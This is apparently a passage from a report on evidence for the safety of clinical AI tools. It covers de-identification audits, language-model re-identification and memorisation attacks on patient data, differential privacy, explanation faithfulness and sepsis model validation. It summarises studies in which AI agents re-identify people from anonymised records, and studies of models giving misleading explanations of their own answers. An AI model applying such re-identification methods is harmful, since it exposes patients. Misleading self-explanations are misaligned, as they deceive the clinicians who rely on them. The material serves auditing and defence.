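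Safe Harbor resembles a checklist, while expert determination is closer to a safety case because an expert has to argue that the risk is acceptable in a given setting. TeMLM's reporting rubric would give that expert much of what they need. The last column shows what the sepsis company might write.

| Element | What the developer reports | The sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What counts as identifying in this context | Names, dates, rare diseases and local ward names |
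| Method | The type and version of the software | Rules plus a trained model, version 2 |
| Verification | How people checked a sample, what errors they found, and the statistical uncertainty | Two people each read the same 1,000 random notes |
| Residual risk | Expected misses, the riskiest types of note, and the remedy | Discharge summaries, which get an extra check |
| Access controls | Who may use the data and under what rules | Named researchers, who agree not to try to identify anyone |

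### What a scan and a sample can show

TeMLM measures the identifiers left in de-identified notes in two steps. A program scans the notes for patterns that look like names, dates or contact details, and people then check a sample to estimate how many identifiers the software missed.

In their worked example, Imanov and colleagues report an average scan score of 0.11, with 0.40 percent of notes (about 2,000) at or above a high-risk threshold of 3. They do not explain what a score of 3 means in terms of patients. This kind of scan can mistake "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for a surname and miss a ward nickname that looks like an ordinary word.

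The hand-checked sample is better evidence, but even a perfect result leaves room for many errors. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random notes and find no missed identifiers. If a share *p* of all notes contains one, the chance of this result is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

The chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent, so that is the 95 percent upper bound. In a collection of 498,000 notes, the size of the TeMLM example, 0.3 percent is about 1,500 notes. To lower the bound to 50 notes, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 notes and still find nothing. At five minutes a note, that would take 2,500 hours.

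The calculation assumes a random sample. TeMLM uses the scan to decide which notes to review first, which is a sensible way to find errors, but reviewers who read only flagged notes would learn nothing about the rest. They also need a random sample of the unflagged notes.

The upper bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every identifier they see. If they spot the identifier in only 80 percent of affected notes, the bound rises from about 1,500 notes to about 1,900. Reviewers who don't know that an abbreviation identifies the hospital could miss it every time, however many notes they read. The annotators in Texas had been trained on local identifiers and still missed some.

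The example collection contains 7.74 million identifiers, so software with 98 percent recall would miss about 155,000 of them. If these were scattered at random, about a quarter of the notes would contain at least one. If a developer claims 98 percent recall but finds no remaining identifiers in 1,000 random notes, either the misses are concentrated in a few notes or one of the figures is wrong.

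Imanov and colleagues don't report recall. Their placeholder figure of 0.984 is an F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the software's deletions that really were identifiers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Very different privacy outcomes can produce the same F1. The table applies three combinations to the 7.74 million identifiers.

| Precision | Recall | F1 | Identifiers left |
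|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.9% | 0.984 | About 244,000 |
| 98.4% | 98.4% | 0.984 | About 124,000 |
| 96.9% | 100% | 0.984 | None |

Choosing de-identification software by its F1 score could leave more names in real patients' notes. In the Texas test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 0.92 and missed 211 identifiers, while DeepSeek V3.2 had an F1 of about 0.82 and missed about 90. DeepSeek's F1 was lower because it made more than three times as many unnecessary deletions. A datasheet should therefore give recall and precision separately.

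### Identifying patients from the clinical story

Software could remove every name and number from a text and still leave the person recognisable. *DP-IPI* (Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a man with chest pain who suffered a brain injury in a prison riot. His wife is the head librarian at the local community college and one of his daughters is reportedly a prosecutor, so many of his neighbours would know who he was.

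Real patients have been just as easy to recognise. Palacios and colleagues cite a 2013 study of hospital records from Washington State that contained no names or addresses. The researcher used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested whether a language model could help an attacker re-identify patients at scale. They took 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and removed identifiers with a widely used program called Philter. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the patient's sex, borough, insurance type and neighbourhood income, and the year and month of the note, from the remaining text.

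The model identified the patient's sex more than 99.7 percent of the time. Safe Harbor does not require removing a patient's sex, so this isn't a failure of the software. The result for boroughs is more worrying. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.78 on de-identified notes and 0.83 on the originals, so removing the identifiers took away little of the information the model used. It scored 0.59 from the diagnosis alone.

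The researchers then used the predictions to narrow a list of patients and picked one at random from those who matched. Their best chance of picking the right person was 0.34 percent, about 37 times the 0.0091 percent they could achieve by guessing the most common answers.

The experiment gave the attacker two large advantages: labelled notes from the same hospital to learn from, and a complete list of the patients. The chance of a correct pick also falls as the list grows. Jiang and colleagues are therefore mistaken to apply the 0.34 percent to everyone in urban America and warn that more than 800,000 people are exposed. However, they used an old model and made the final guess at random, and a real attacker could use a stronger model and search the web for the remaining clues.

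Recent experiments outside medicine suggest that AI tools can re-identify people from anonymised data. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AI agents very sparse records from a well-known set of anonymised Netflix film ratings. The agents identified 79.2 percent of the people, compared with 56.0 percent for an older matching method. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports that another team used language models to identify 9 of 33 scientists from anonymised interviews. Film ratings and interviews differ from ward notes, and few patients have as much about them online as a scientist does. Still, a re-identification test done with last year's tools may understate this year's risk, so a datasheet should give the date of the test and the tools used.

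### What a trained model remembers

Even if a company releases only its model and keeps the clinical notes private, the model can repeat parts of its training data. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to diagnose disease, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. They deliberately left the identifiers in. When they prompted the model with text from those records, its 10,000 answers contained 3,192 identifiers from the originals: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. At least some of the names probably belonged to doctors.

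De-identifying the records first would have prevented much, but not all, of this. The researchers read 200 of the answers that overlapped most clearly with the records. They found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, though 23 were only the patient's sex. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as alcohol abuse or a death in the family, that ordinary de-identification would not remove.

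Stopping training early does not reliably prevent copying either. In a similar model, copying rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A developer that stopped training at the most accurate version would still have a model that copied.

Memorisation is harder to detect in a model that predicts medical events than in one that writes text. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on coded hospital records. Its score for predicting a sensitive infection rose from 0.55, little better than chance, when given only the patient's age to 0.74 when given the first 50 codes in the record. The higher score does not necessarily show memorisation, because a model can infer HIV from a very low count of a certain immune cell, much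 as a doctor would.

The researchers were more suspicious when the model predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from little more than a history of falls. To investigate such cases, they changed the patient's age and checked whether the prediction changed sharply, which could mean that the model had memorized one person's record. The test is useful, but its results are ambiguous because many illnesses depend on age.

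In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell memorisation apart from medical knowledge. They assigned each of 228,508 patients the letter A or B at random, added it to the end of the patient's record, and trained a model on these records. Medical knowledge can't help the model guess a random letter, so a model that guesses it better than chance must have memorised something about individual patients.

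The model scored 0.549 for patients in its training data and 0.500 for others, which is a real but very weak effect. A model that the researchers deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000, so the test can detect strong memorisation. They also tried to make a model without the letters reveal diagnoses of depression. It did so in 16.4 percent of attempts for patients in its training data and 16.8 percent for others. Stibbe and colleagues caution that this doesn't rule out memorisation, because their prompts were short and the diagnosis might have appeared if the model had been allowed to write more.

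The Yale model was about 160 times larger and was trained on free text, which may explain why it repeated so much more. A developer therefore can't rely on a reassuring result from another developer's model. The sepsis tool carries less risk than a model that writes discharge summaries, because it produces only a flag, but an attacker might still work out whether a particular patient was in its training data.

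### What differential privacy guarantees

All these tests show only that certain attacks failed. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried. The developer adds random noise during training so that no single record can have much influence on the model. If *D* and *D*′ are two datasets that differ by one record, then for any set of possible results *S*:

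P(result from *D* is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result from *D*′ is in *S*) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε at 2, including a patient's record can make a result at most about 7 times as likely. An ε of 6 gives a weak guarantee because the limit rises to about 400 times, so a result that had a 0.1 percent chance without the record could have a 40 percent chance with it.

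Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, measured how much such guarantees reduce performance. Their models assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. Without differential privacy, the F1 score was 0.52. The best private model scored 0.33 with ε at 6 and 0.26 with ε at 2. An attack that tried to tell which summaries the model had trained on scored 0.565 against the ordinary model and about 0.5, or chance, against the private ones. The private models resisted this attack far better than their formal guarantee required, but they were much worse at assigning codes. A sepsis tool that lost a similar share of its accuracy to privacy protection might miss cases of sepsis.

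How much performance a model loses to privacy protection depends on the task. *PrivMedChat* (2026) reports that a private medical chatbot gave answers about as close to the reference answers as an ordinary one did. But matching the wording or general meaning of a reference answer is a less demanding test than choosing the right diagnosis code.

The guarantee also has limits that a privacy score might not show. Dufour and Duncan limited the influence of each discharge summary, so a patient with three hospital stays has a weaker guarantee than a patient with one. Differential privacy also doesn't stop people from inferring things from general patterns. If a model learns that people who take a certain drug usually have HIV, anyone who knows that a neighbour takes it can guess that the neighbour has HIV, whether or not the neighbour's record was in the data. And a private model doesn't protect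 the original notes if somebody shares those too.

Some researchers apply differential privacy to the notes themselves by replacing words at random. Baroud and colleagues show that this can change the clinical facts. When an existing method rewrote the whole note about the man with chest pain, "Hepatitis C" became "Hiv C". Their own method, which rewrites only the passages that might identify someone, kept the hepatitis but changed his 30 years of smoking to a history of alcohol use.

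The guarantee covers only the words the software replaces, one at a time. Even at the strictest setting for this method, an ε of 25, the permitted factor is about 72 billion, so the formula guarantees almost no privacy and only testing can show whether the method works. The software that chooses the passages found 94 percent of indirect identifiers overall, but only 37 percent of those describing unusual circumstances, which can be the most revealing.

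### When the evidence exposes patients

A reader who wants to check a privacy claim needs details, and those details can identify people. Suppose the sepsis company's log records that it selected patients with a named rare disease who were admitted in a particular week. Anyone who knew such a patient could conclude that she was in the data. A table of results by age and sex might show that the tool missed the only case among women over 90.

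Hashes can leak information too. A seven-digit patient number has only ten million possible values, so a laptop could hash them all within a minute or so and find the match. Nobody can reconstruct a large file from its hash, so the company should publish hashes of whole files and never of single patient numbers.

TeMLM asks developers to name the types of note their software handles badly, but this disclosure shows attackers as well as auditors where to look.

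Imanov and colleagues acknowledge that strict access controls reduce outside scrutiny and that aggressive de-identification makes data less useful. They ask developers to state these trade-offs openly but do not claim to resolve them. In practice, they address the trade-offs by separating public and private bundles.

The split removes most of the risk from logs, but the public bundle needs its own privacy check. The usual way to keep tables from revealing information about individual patients is to leave out very small groups, but those may be the patients for whom a hospital most needs to know whether the tool works. Hospital B, with its older patients, would want the results for women over 90. The company could combine age groups in the public version and keep the more detailed table for auditors.

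The split also prevents outsiders from checking the most important privacy figures. Palacios and colleagues took a similar approach, publishing their code and summary results but keeping the notes inside the hospital. Readers can criticise their method but can't search the notes for identifiers that everyone overlooked.

Under the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), assessors judge auditability and data protection separately before considering them together. This would suit TeMLM, because a company that withholds everything might score well on privacy while leaving nobody able to confirm the score.

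An independent auditor could do much of the checking inside Hospital A. She could read 300 randomly chosen notes with someone who knows the hospital's abbreviations, and publish only the number of missed identifiers. If she found none, the upper bound on the share of notes with a missed identifier would be about 1 percent. The company could claim a tighter bound from its own 1,000 notes, but Hospital B would have better reason to believe the auditor's. The audit would let one more person read 300 patients' notes, a small and controllable loss of privacy.

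## Whether explanations of a model count as safety evidence

Records of a tool's data and testing don't explain why it flagged a particular patient. Some developers therefore supply a reason with each output, such as the words in the notes that raised a patient's score. A company might want to use these reasons as evidence in its safety case.

### Interpretable results and explained outputs

Suppose the tool gives a patient a sepsis score of 0.7. To interpret it, a nurse needs to know whether 0.7 means a 70 percent chance of sepsis or only a high rank, what score triggers a flag, and which kinds of patients the company tested the tool on. A model card can provide all of this information. It is the same for every patient, and an auditor can check it, for example by counting how many patients who scored about 0.7 had sepsis.

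An explanation of a single output is meant to show why the model produced it, for example why it gave a particular patient a score of 0.7. Developers can produce these explanations in several ways. Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to the output, a saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model, and a counterfactual shows what small change to the input would have changed the output. A language model can also write a rationale in prose.

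The best-known attribution method, SHAP, compares predictions made with different combinations of inputs and averages the difference each input makes. The contributions add up to the gap between the patient's prediction and a reference value:

prediction − reference = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

Imagine a sepsis model that uses measurements instead of notes. Its reference value is a 10 percent risk, and it gives one patient a risk of 40 percent. SHAP might divide the 30-point gap as follows:

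| Input | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Temperature | +15 points |
| Heart rate | +12 points |
| Lactate, a blood test that often rises in sepsis | +8 points |
| Age | −5 points |

These figures describe the model's arithmetic. They don't show that the patient has sepsis, or that a high lactate causes it.

In one experiment, ordinary documentation helped people about as much as explanations did. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) gave all 121 participants AI advice and divided them into three groups. The group that also saw figures for the model's overall performance correctly identified 62 percent of the infections, compared with 60 percent for the group that saw feature contributions and 62 percent for the group that saw examples.

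The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on the subject in March 2025. According to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, participants thought that regulators mainly need "global" explanations of a model's behaviour across all its predictions, while clinicians need "local" ones for individual patients. They recommended model cards to help users understand a model's limits, and warned that too much detail can reduce users' confidence while too little can lead to blind trust.

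### A framework for putting explanations in safety files

Robert Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, has made the most detailed proposal for using explanations as evidence under England's safety standards. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) presents it as the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF). At each of five checkpoints, the supplier puts explanations into a file it already keeps, so the framework adds no new documents.

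| Checkpoint | What the supplier adds | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | The inputs that influence the model most, and signs of bias | Hazard log |
| Validation and verification | Explanations of single cases, compared with clinical reasoning | Clinical risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Evidence that clinicians can understand and use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
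| Risk control | A summary linking the explanations to the remaining risks | Clinical safety case |
| Monitoring after release | Changes in the explanations over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated sepsis warning system that uses vital signs and laboratory results. In the simulation, SHAP shows that the model relies too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The model might therefore miss patients whose sepsis looks unusual, so the supplier records this hazard in its log. After the supplier adds data and retrains the model, SHAP shows a better balance, and explanations of single cases match what doctors would expect. After release, the supplier watches for shifts in each input's importance.

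A simulation of this kind can show where a finding would go in the paperwork, but not that SHAP would find a real hazard, because Gigiu chose the hazard and reports no data. Even in the simulated scenario, the evidence that retraining fixed the problem is incomplete. A model with more balanced inputs does not necessarily detect more sepsis, so the supplier would need to count the unusual cases the model missed before and after retraining.

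Gigiu calls explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive", a weaker claim than the checkpoints might suggest, and acknowledges that nobody has tried the ECSF in a working NHS service. SHAP and similar methods can give different results depending on how they sample the data, so Gigiu asks suppliers to report how stable their explanations are and to link each one to hashes of the model or data.

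### The "false hope" argument

The best-known case against relying on explanations predates the ECSF by four years. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that existing explanation methods were unlikely to build trust, reveal a model's reasoning or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They wanted developers to test models rigorously on both internal and external data, and cautioned regulators against requiring explanations.

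Their objection is mainly to explanations of single cases. A saliency map shows which part of an image influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. If the map highlights the lower part of a lung on a chest X-ray, a doctor who sees pneumonia there may assume that the model detected it too, even if the model was responding to a tube in the same place. Saliency maps can also highlight the wrong place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 comparison in which the maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays.

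In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA* that tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model and some with a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time.

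| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered about 2.3 points of accuracy, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

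Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the problem with images does not apply equally to health records. Unlike a single pixel, a glucose level means something to a doctor, so a doctor who learns that a prediction depended on glucose can judge whether that makes sense. This is a good point about models that use measurements, but ward notes are a harder case, because a word like "fever" has a clear meaning but the sepsis tool might respond to it differently in "no fever overnight".

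They also deny that one must choose between explanations and clinical trials. A developer could use explanations to discard an implausible model before spending money on a trial, and a hospital could use them to notice new faults afterwards. They answer the objection that people misread explanations by arguing that researchers often misuse *p*-values too, yet nobody takes this as a reason to abandon significance testing. Training staff to read explanations may well help, but a safety case would still need evidence that the trained staff make better decisions.

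### Later trials with clinicians

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with scans. Some worked without AI, and the others had advice from GPT-4, by then an old model. The advice was either a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step account of the model's reasoning. Radiologists with step-by-step accounts were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those with a bare diagnosis.

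Some of that gain may have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. After adjusting for whether the advice was correct, the researchers still found an advantage for the step-by-step format. But when they included only cases in which GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, they found no significant benefit.

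In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed 30 percent of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when these came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25 and 31 percent when they came without it. These figures give little support to the study's suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's mistakes. Radiologists were far more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis at the top of a ranked list, which they did 63 to 80 percent of the time. Whether the explanation was correct had little effect.

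The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) describes a study in which saliency maps added little to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons. The surgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent to 87.7 percent with the prediction and to 88.5 percent with the map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias.

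Wider reviews report mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice, but it also reports that some clinicians relied on AI too much when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' existing attitudes to it had more consistent effects than explanations did.

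A hospital could test whether its staff use a model's explanations with a method from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026). In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons for a recommended insulin dose so that they made no sense, without telling the doctors. If doctors accept a dose as readily with nonsensical reasons as with real ones, the explanations are reassuring them but not informing their decisions.

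### How a faithfulness test works

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model did, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. Doctors can judge plausibility by reading, but testing faithfulness requires running the model again.

Suppose the sepsis tool attributes the flag on bed 12 to a temperature of 39.2°C. A tester changes the figure to 37.0°C, leaves the rest of the note unchanged and reruns the tool. If the score falls from 0.70 to 0.40, temperature did affect it. If the score falls only to 0.69, the explanation is probably wrong. The tester should also change something the explanation left out, such as the length of the note. If that lowers the score, the explanation omitted a real cause.

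This result may be misleading. The note might mention the fever twice, so that changing one mention has no effect. It might also describe shivering and cold sweats, which would be odd alongside a normal temperature. The model may then be responding to a kind of note that was absent from its training data.

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) applied this idea to patients who lack some test results. The model predicted whether people with mild memory and thinking problems would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. For 307 patients with complete records, Kamalov hid the results of every possible combination of four costly tests, then restored them to see what changed.

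The explanations gave credit to tests whose results were missing. The size of this error is the share of total credit, ignoring plus and minus signs, that goes to missing inputs. In the SHAP example above, the contributions total 40 points when signs are ignored. If nobody had measured lactate and the software had filled in an estimate, 8 of those points, or 20 percent, would go to the missing test. Across five common ways of handling missing data, Kamalov found average shares of 12 to 23 percent. With all four tests missing, the averages rose to between 28 and 45 percent.

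The model still predicted well, scoring 0.88 to 0.90 with tests missing and about 0.91 with complete data, where 0.5 is chance. Good accuracy therefore does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Some of the credit may be legitimate, since the absence of a test can be informative. For example, a doctor who orders no lactate test may not be worried about sepsis. The measurement also depends on SHAP's reference value. One method appeared to make no such error with one reference value and an error of 18 percent with another. A model card that reports attributions should therefore state the reference value.

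Kamalov then had four language models turn the attributions into 51,200 reports for doctors. Three were small open models and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5. The open models' reports acknowledged the missing tests only 48 percent of the time when the prompt did not mention that any were missing, and 88 percent of the time when the prompt named them.

The reports were much less reliable on whether a missing test would change the prediction, which a doctor would want to know when deciding whether to order it. Before any checking, the open models were right 27 to 41 percent of the time. Only 6 to 17 percent of Claude's statements were right when it wrote in ordinary prose, but a fixed template raised this to 82 percent. Software then checked each statement by restoring the test result and rerunning the prediction model, and sent errors back for correction. Accuracy rose to 69 percent for the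 open models and 99.9 percent for Claude. It is probably better to calculate the answer by rerunning the prediction model with different possible results than to ask a language model to guess it.

In a sample of 50 reports by the open models, a physician confirmed that 27 contained errors the checking software had missed. These reports misstated a fact about the patient or gave the wrong direction for an effect, such as treating a factor that lowered the risk as one that raised it. Claude almost never got a direction wrong.

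### When a model explains itself

Kamalov's language models described another model's prediction. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for language models that explain their own answers. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, including ones on heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two facts, such as the patient's age.

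A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and had to predict its answer to the other, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the prediction. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the most there could have been:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 70 to 79 percent is a gain of 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

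The test has an advantage over earlier ones, which looked for reasoning errors or tried to trick a model into giving a false reason. Those tests reveal less as models improve, because better models make fewer such errors. Mayne and colleagues also found that 5 to 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, citing a principle of avoiding active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

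These results support using self-explanations to learn how a model tends to behave. They give much less support for trusting the explanation of a particular flag, because a nurse cannot tell whether it is one of the misleading ones. The test also measures whether people can predict the model's answer, not whether that answer is correct.

### Claims that explanations can support

An explanation that reveals a problem is more useful to a safety case than one that reveals nothing unusual. Suppose SHAP attributions show that the sepsis tool relies heavily on the ward's name. The company can confirm the fault by removing the name and rerunning the tool, so SHAP's imperfections matter little. If the attributions look sensible, the tool may still have a fault that SHAP missed.

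| Claim about the sepsis tool | What an explanation adds | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to the length of a note | A reason to suspect it | A test on notes of the same length |
| Retraining fixed a fault | A sign that the model now uses different inputs | Fewer missed cases in new data |
| It works as it did at release | An early warning if the important inputs change | Regular counts of missed cases and false flags |
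| Nurses reject more false flags when they see reasons | Nothing by itself | A trial that includes wrong flags |
| The flag on bed 12 is right | Something for a doctor to check | An examination and tests |

Explanations are therefore useful evidence in the first three rows, where the company can follow them up with a direct test. They can't establish the last claim, because even a perfectly faithful explanation shows only why the tool raised the flag, and the tool may have learned a misleading pattern from Hospital A's billing codes.

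If the company displays explanations on the ward, they also belong in the hazard log as a possible source of harm. A nurse might read a convincing explanation for a patient's low score and skip an observation round. The company could show explanations only for scores that aren't low, and Hospital B could include some deliberately wrong explanations in training to see which staff notice.

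## Whether documents predict or improve safe use in hospitals

An accurate card protects patients only if a hospital can use it to predict how the tool will perform on its own wards, and if someone there acts on that information. Even when every figure on the card is true, the hospital may not be able to predict local performance from it.

### The same card at two hospitals

The earlier calculation of Hospital B's false alarms can be written as a general formula. It combines the tool's sensitivity (the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags), its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis for whom it stays silent) and the prevalence (the share of patients who have sepsis). The result is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are right:

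PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose the sepsis tool's card gives a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

| | 10% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
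| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 14% |

The card is accurate at both hospitals. The second hospital would need a tool with about 98 percent specificity to match the first hospital's 47 percent.

A hospital that knows its own sepsis rate can estimate a model's positive predictive value (PPV) for its own patients before buying it, provided the model card reports sensitivity and specificity. A card that gave only the developer's PPV would mislead any hospital with a different sepsis rate. The estimate also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at every hospital, but the history of the most widely studied sepsis model shows that they are not.

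### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, while an independent evaluation found 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an independent test of a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18 percent of stays, and only about 12 percent of its alerts were right. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, the group an early warning could help most.

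Much of the gap came from definitions. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepts in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Epic's figures may well have been correct under its own definition, but a hospital buying an early warning tool needed to know how the model performed before doctors noticed sepsis. A datasheet that disclosed both of Epic's choices would have given a careful buyer reason to doubt the figures, but not enough information to calculate the Michigan team's result of 0.63.

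*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests of the first model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A comparison of nine hospitals in one network suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill (Michigan Medicine, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

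In 2022 Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, figures for which the paper cites a video call with two people at Epic. The independent results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the vendor's figures were a fair guide, though their range was slightly too narrow.

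To compare the four systems, Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60 percent of cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
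| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Michigan had the least reliable alerts because the model's specificity was much lower there, although prevalence alone would have made MetroHealth's the least reliable. The thresholds differ just as much. At MetroHealth's threshold of 35, Michigan's model would have caught fewer than 60 percent of cases, and no card written at MetroHealth could have shown how far below 60 percent it would fall.

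The 60 percent sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a routine blood count was available. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice. At Michigan, these patients were 30 percent of all sepsis cases, and if they count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of cases there. Hospitals would not learn this from a card that reported only the headline sensitivity. If the card also described the exclusion, they could check how quickly their own laboratories return blood counts.

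The model's measured performance still depends on the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, during which no clinician saw the results. The same predictions had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions. Under the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, the AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test. At one threshold that caught 82 percent of cases, staff would have had to assess almost nine patients to find one with sepsis.

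This was the right kind of test for a hospital to run before switching a model on. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026), a systematic review, similarly concludes that models across the field often do well within a single study but that their performance in new populations "remains uncertain." A hospital can use a good model card to decide what to check and roughly what to expect, but only local data can show how the model will perform there.

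### Drift after installation

Even a local test goes out of date because of drift, a change over time in the patients, the records or the way staff work that can make a model less accurate.

One common check on the patient mix is the population stability index (PSI). The hospital sorts patients into groups and compares each group's share now, *a*, with its share at the start, *b*:

PSI = (*a*₁ − *b*₁) × ln(*a*₁/*b*₁) + … + (*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ) × ln(*a*ₙ/*b*ₙ)

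Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is 0 if no group's share has changed, and a change in either direction raises it. Suppose Hospital B's patients become older in the year after it installs the sepsis tool:

| Age | At installation | A year later | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| 65 to 80 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 80 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

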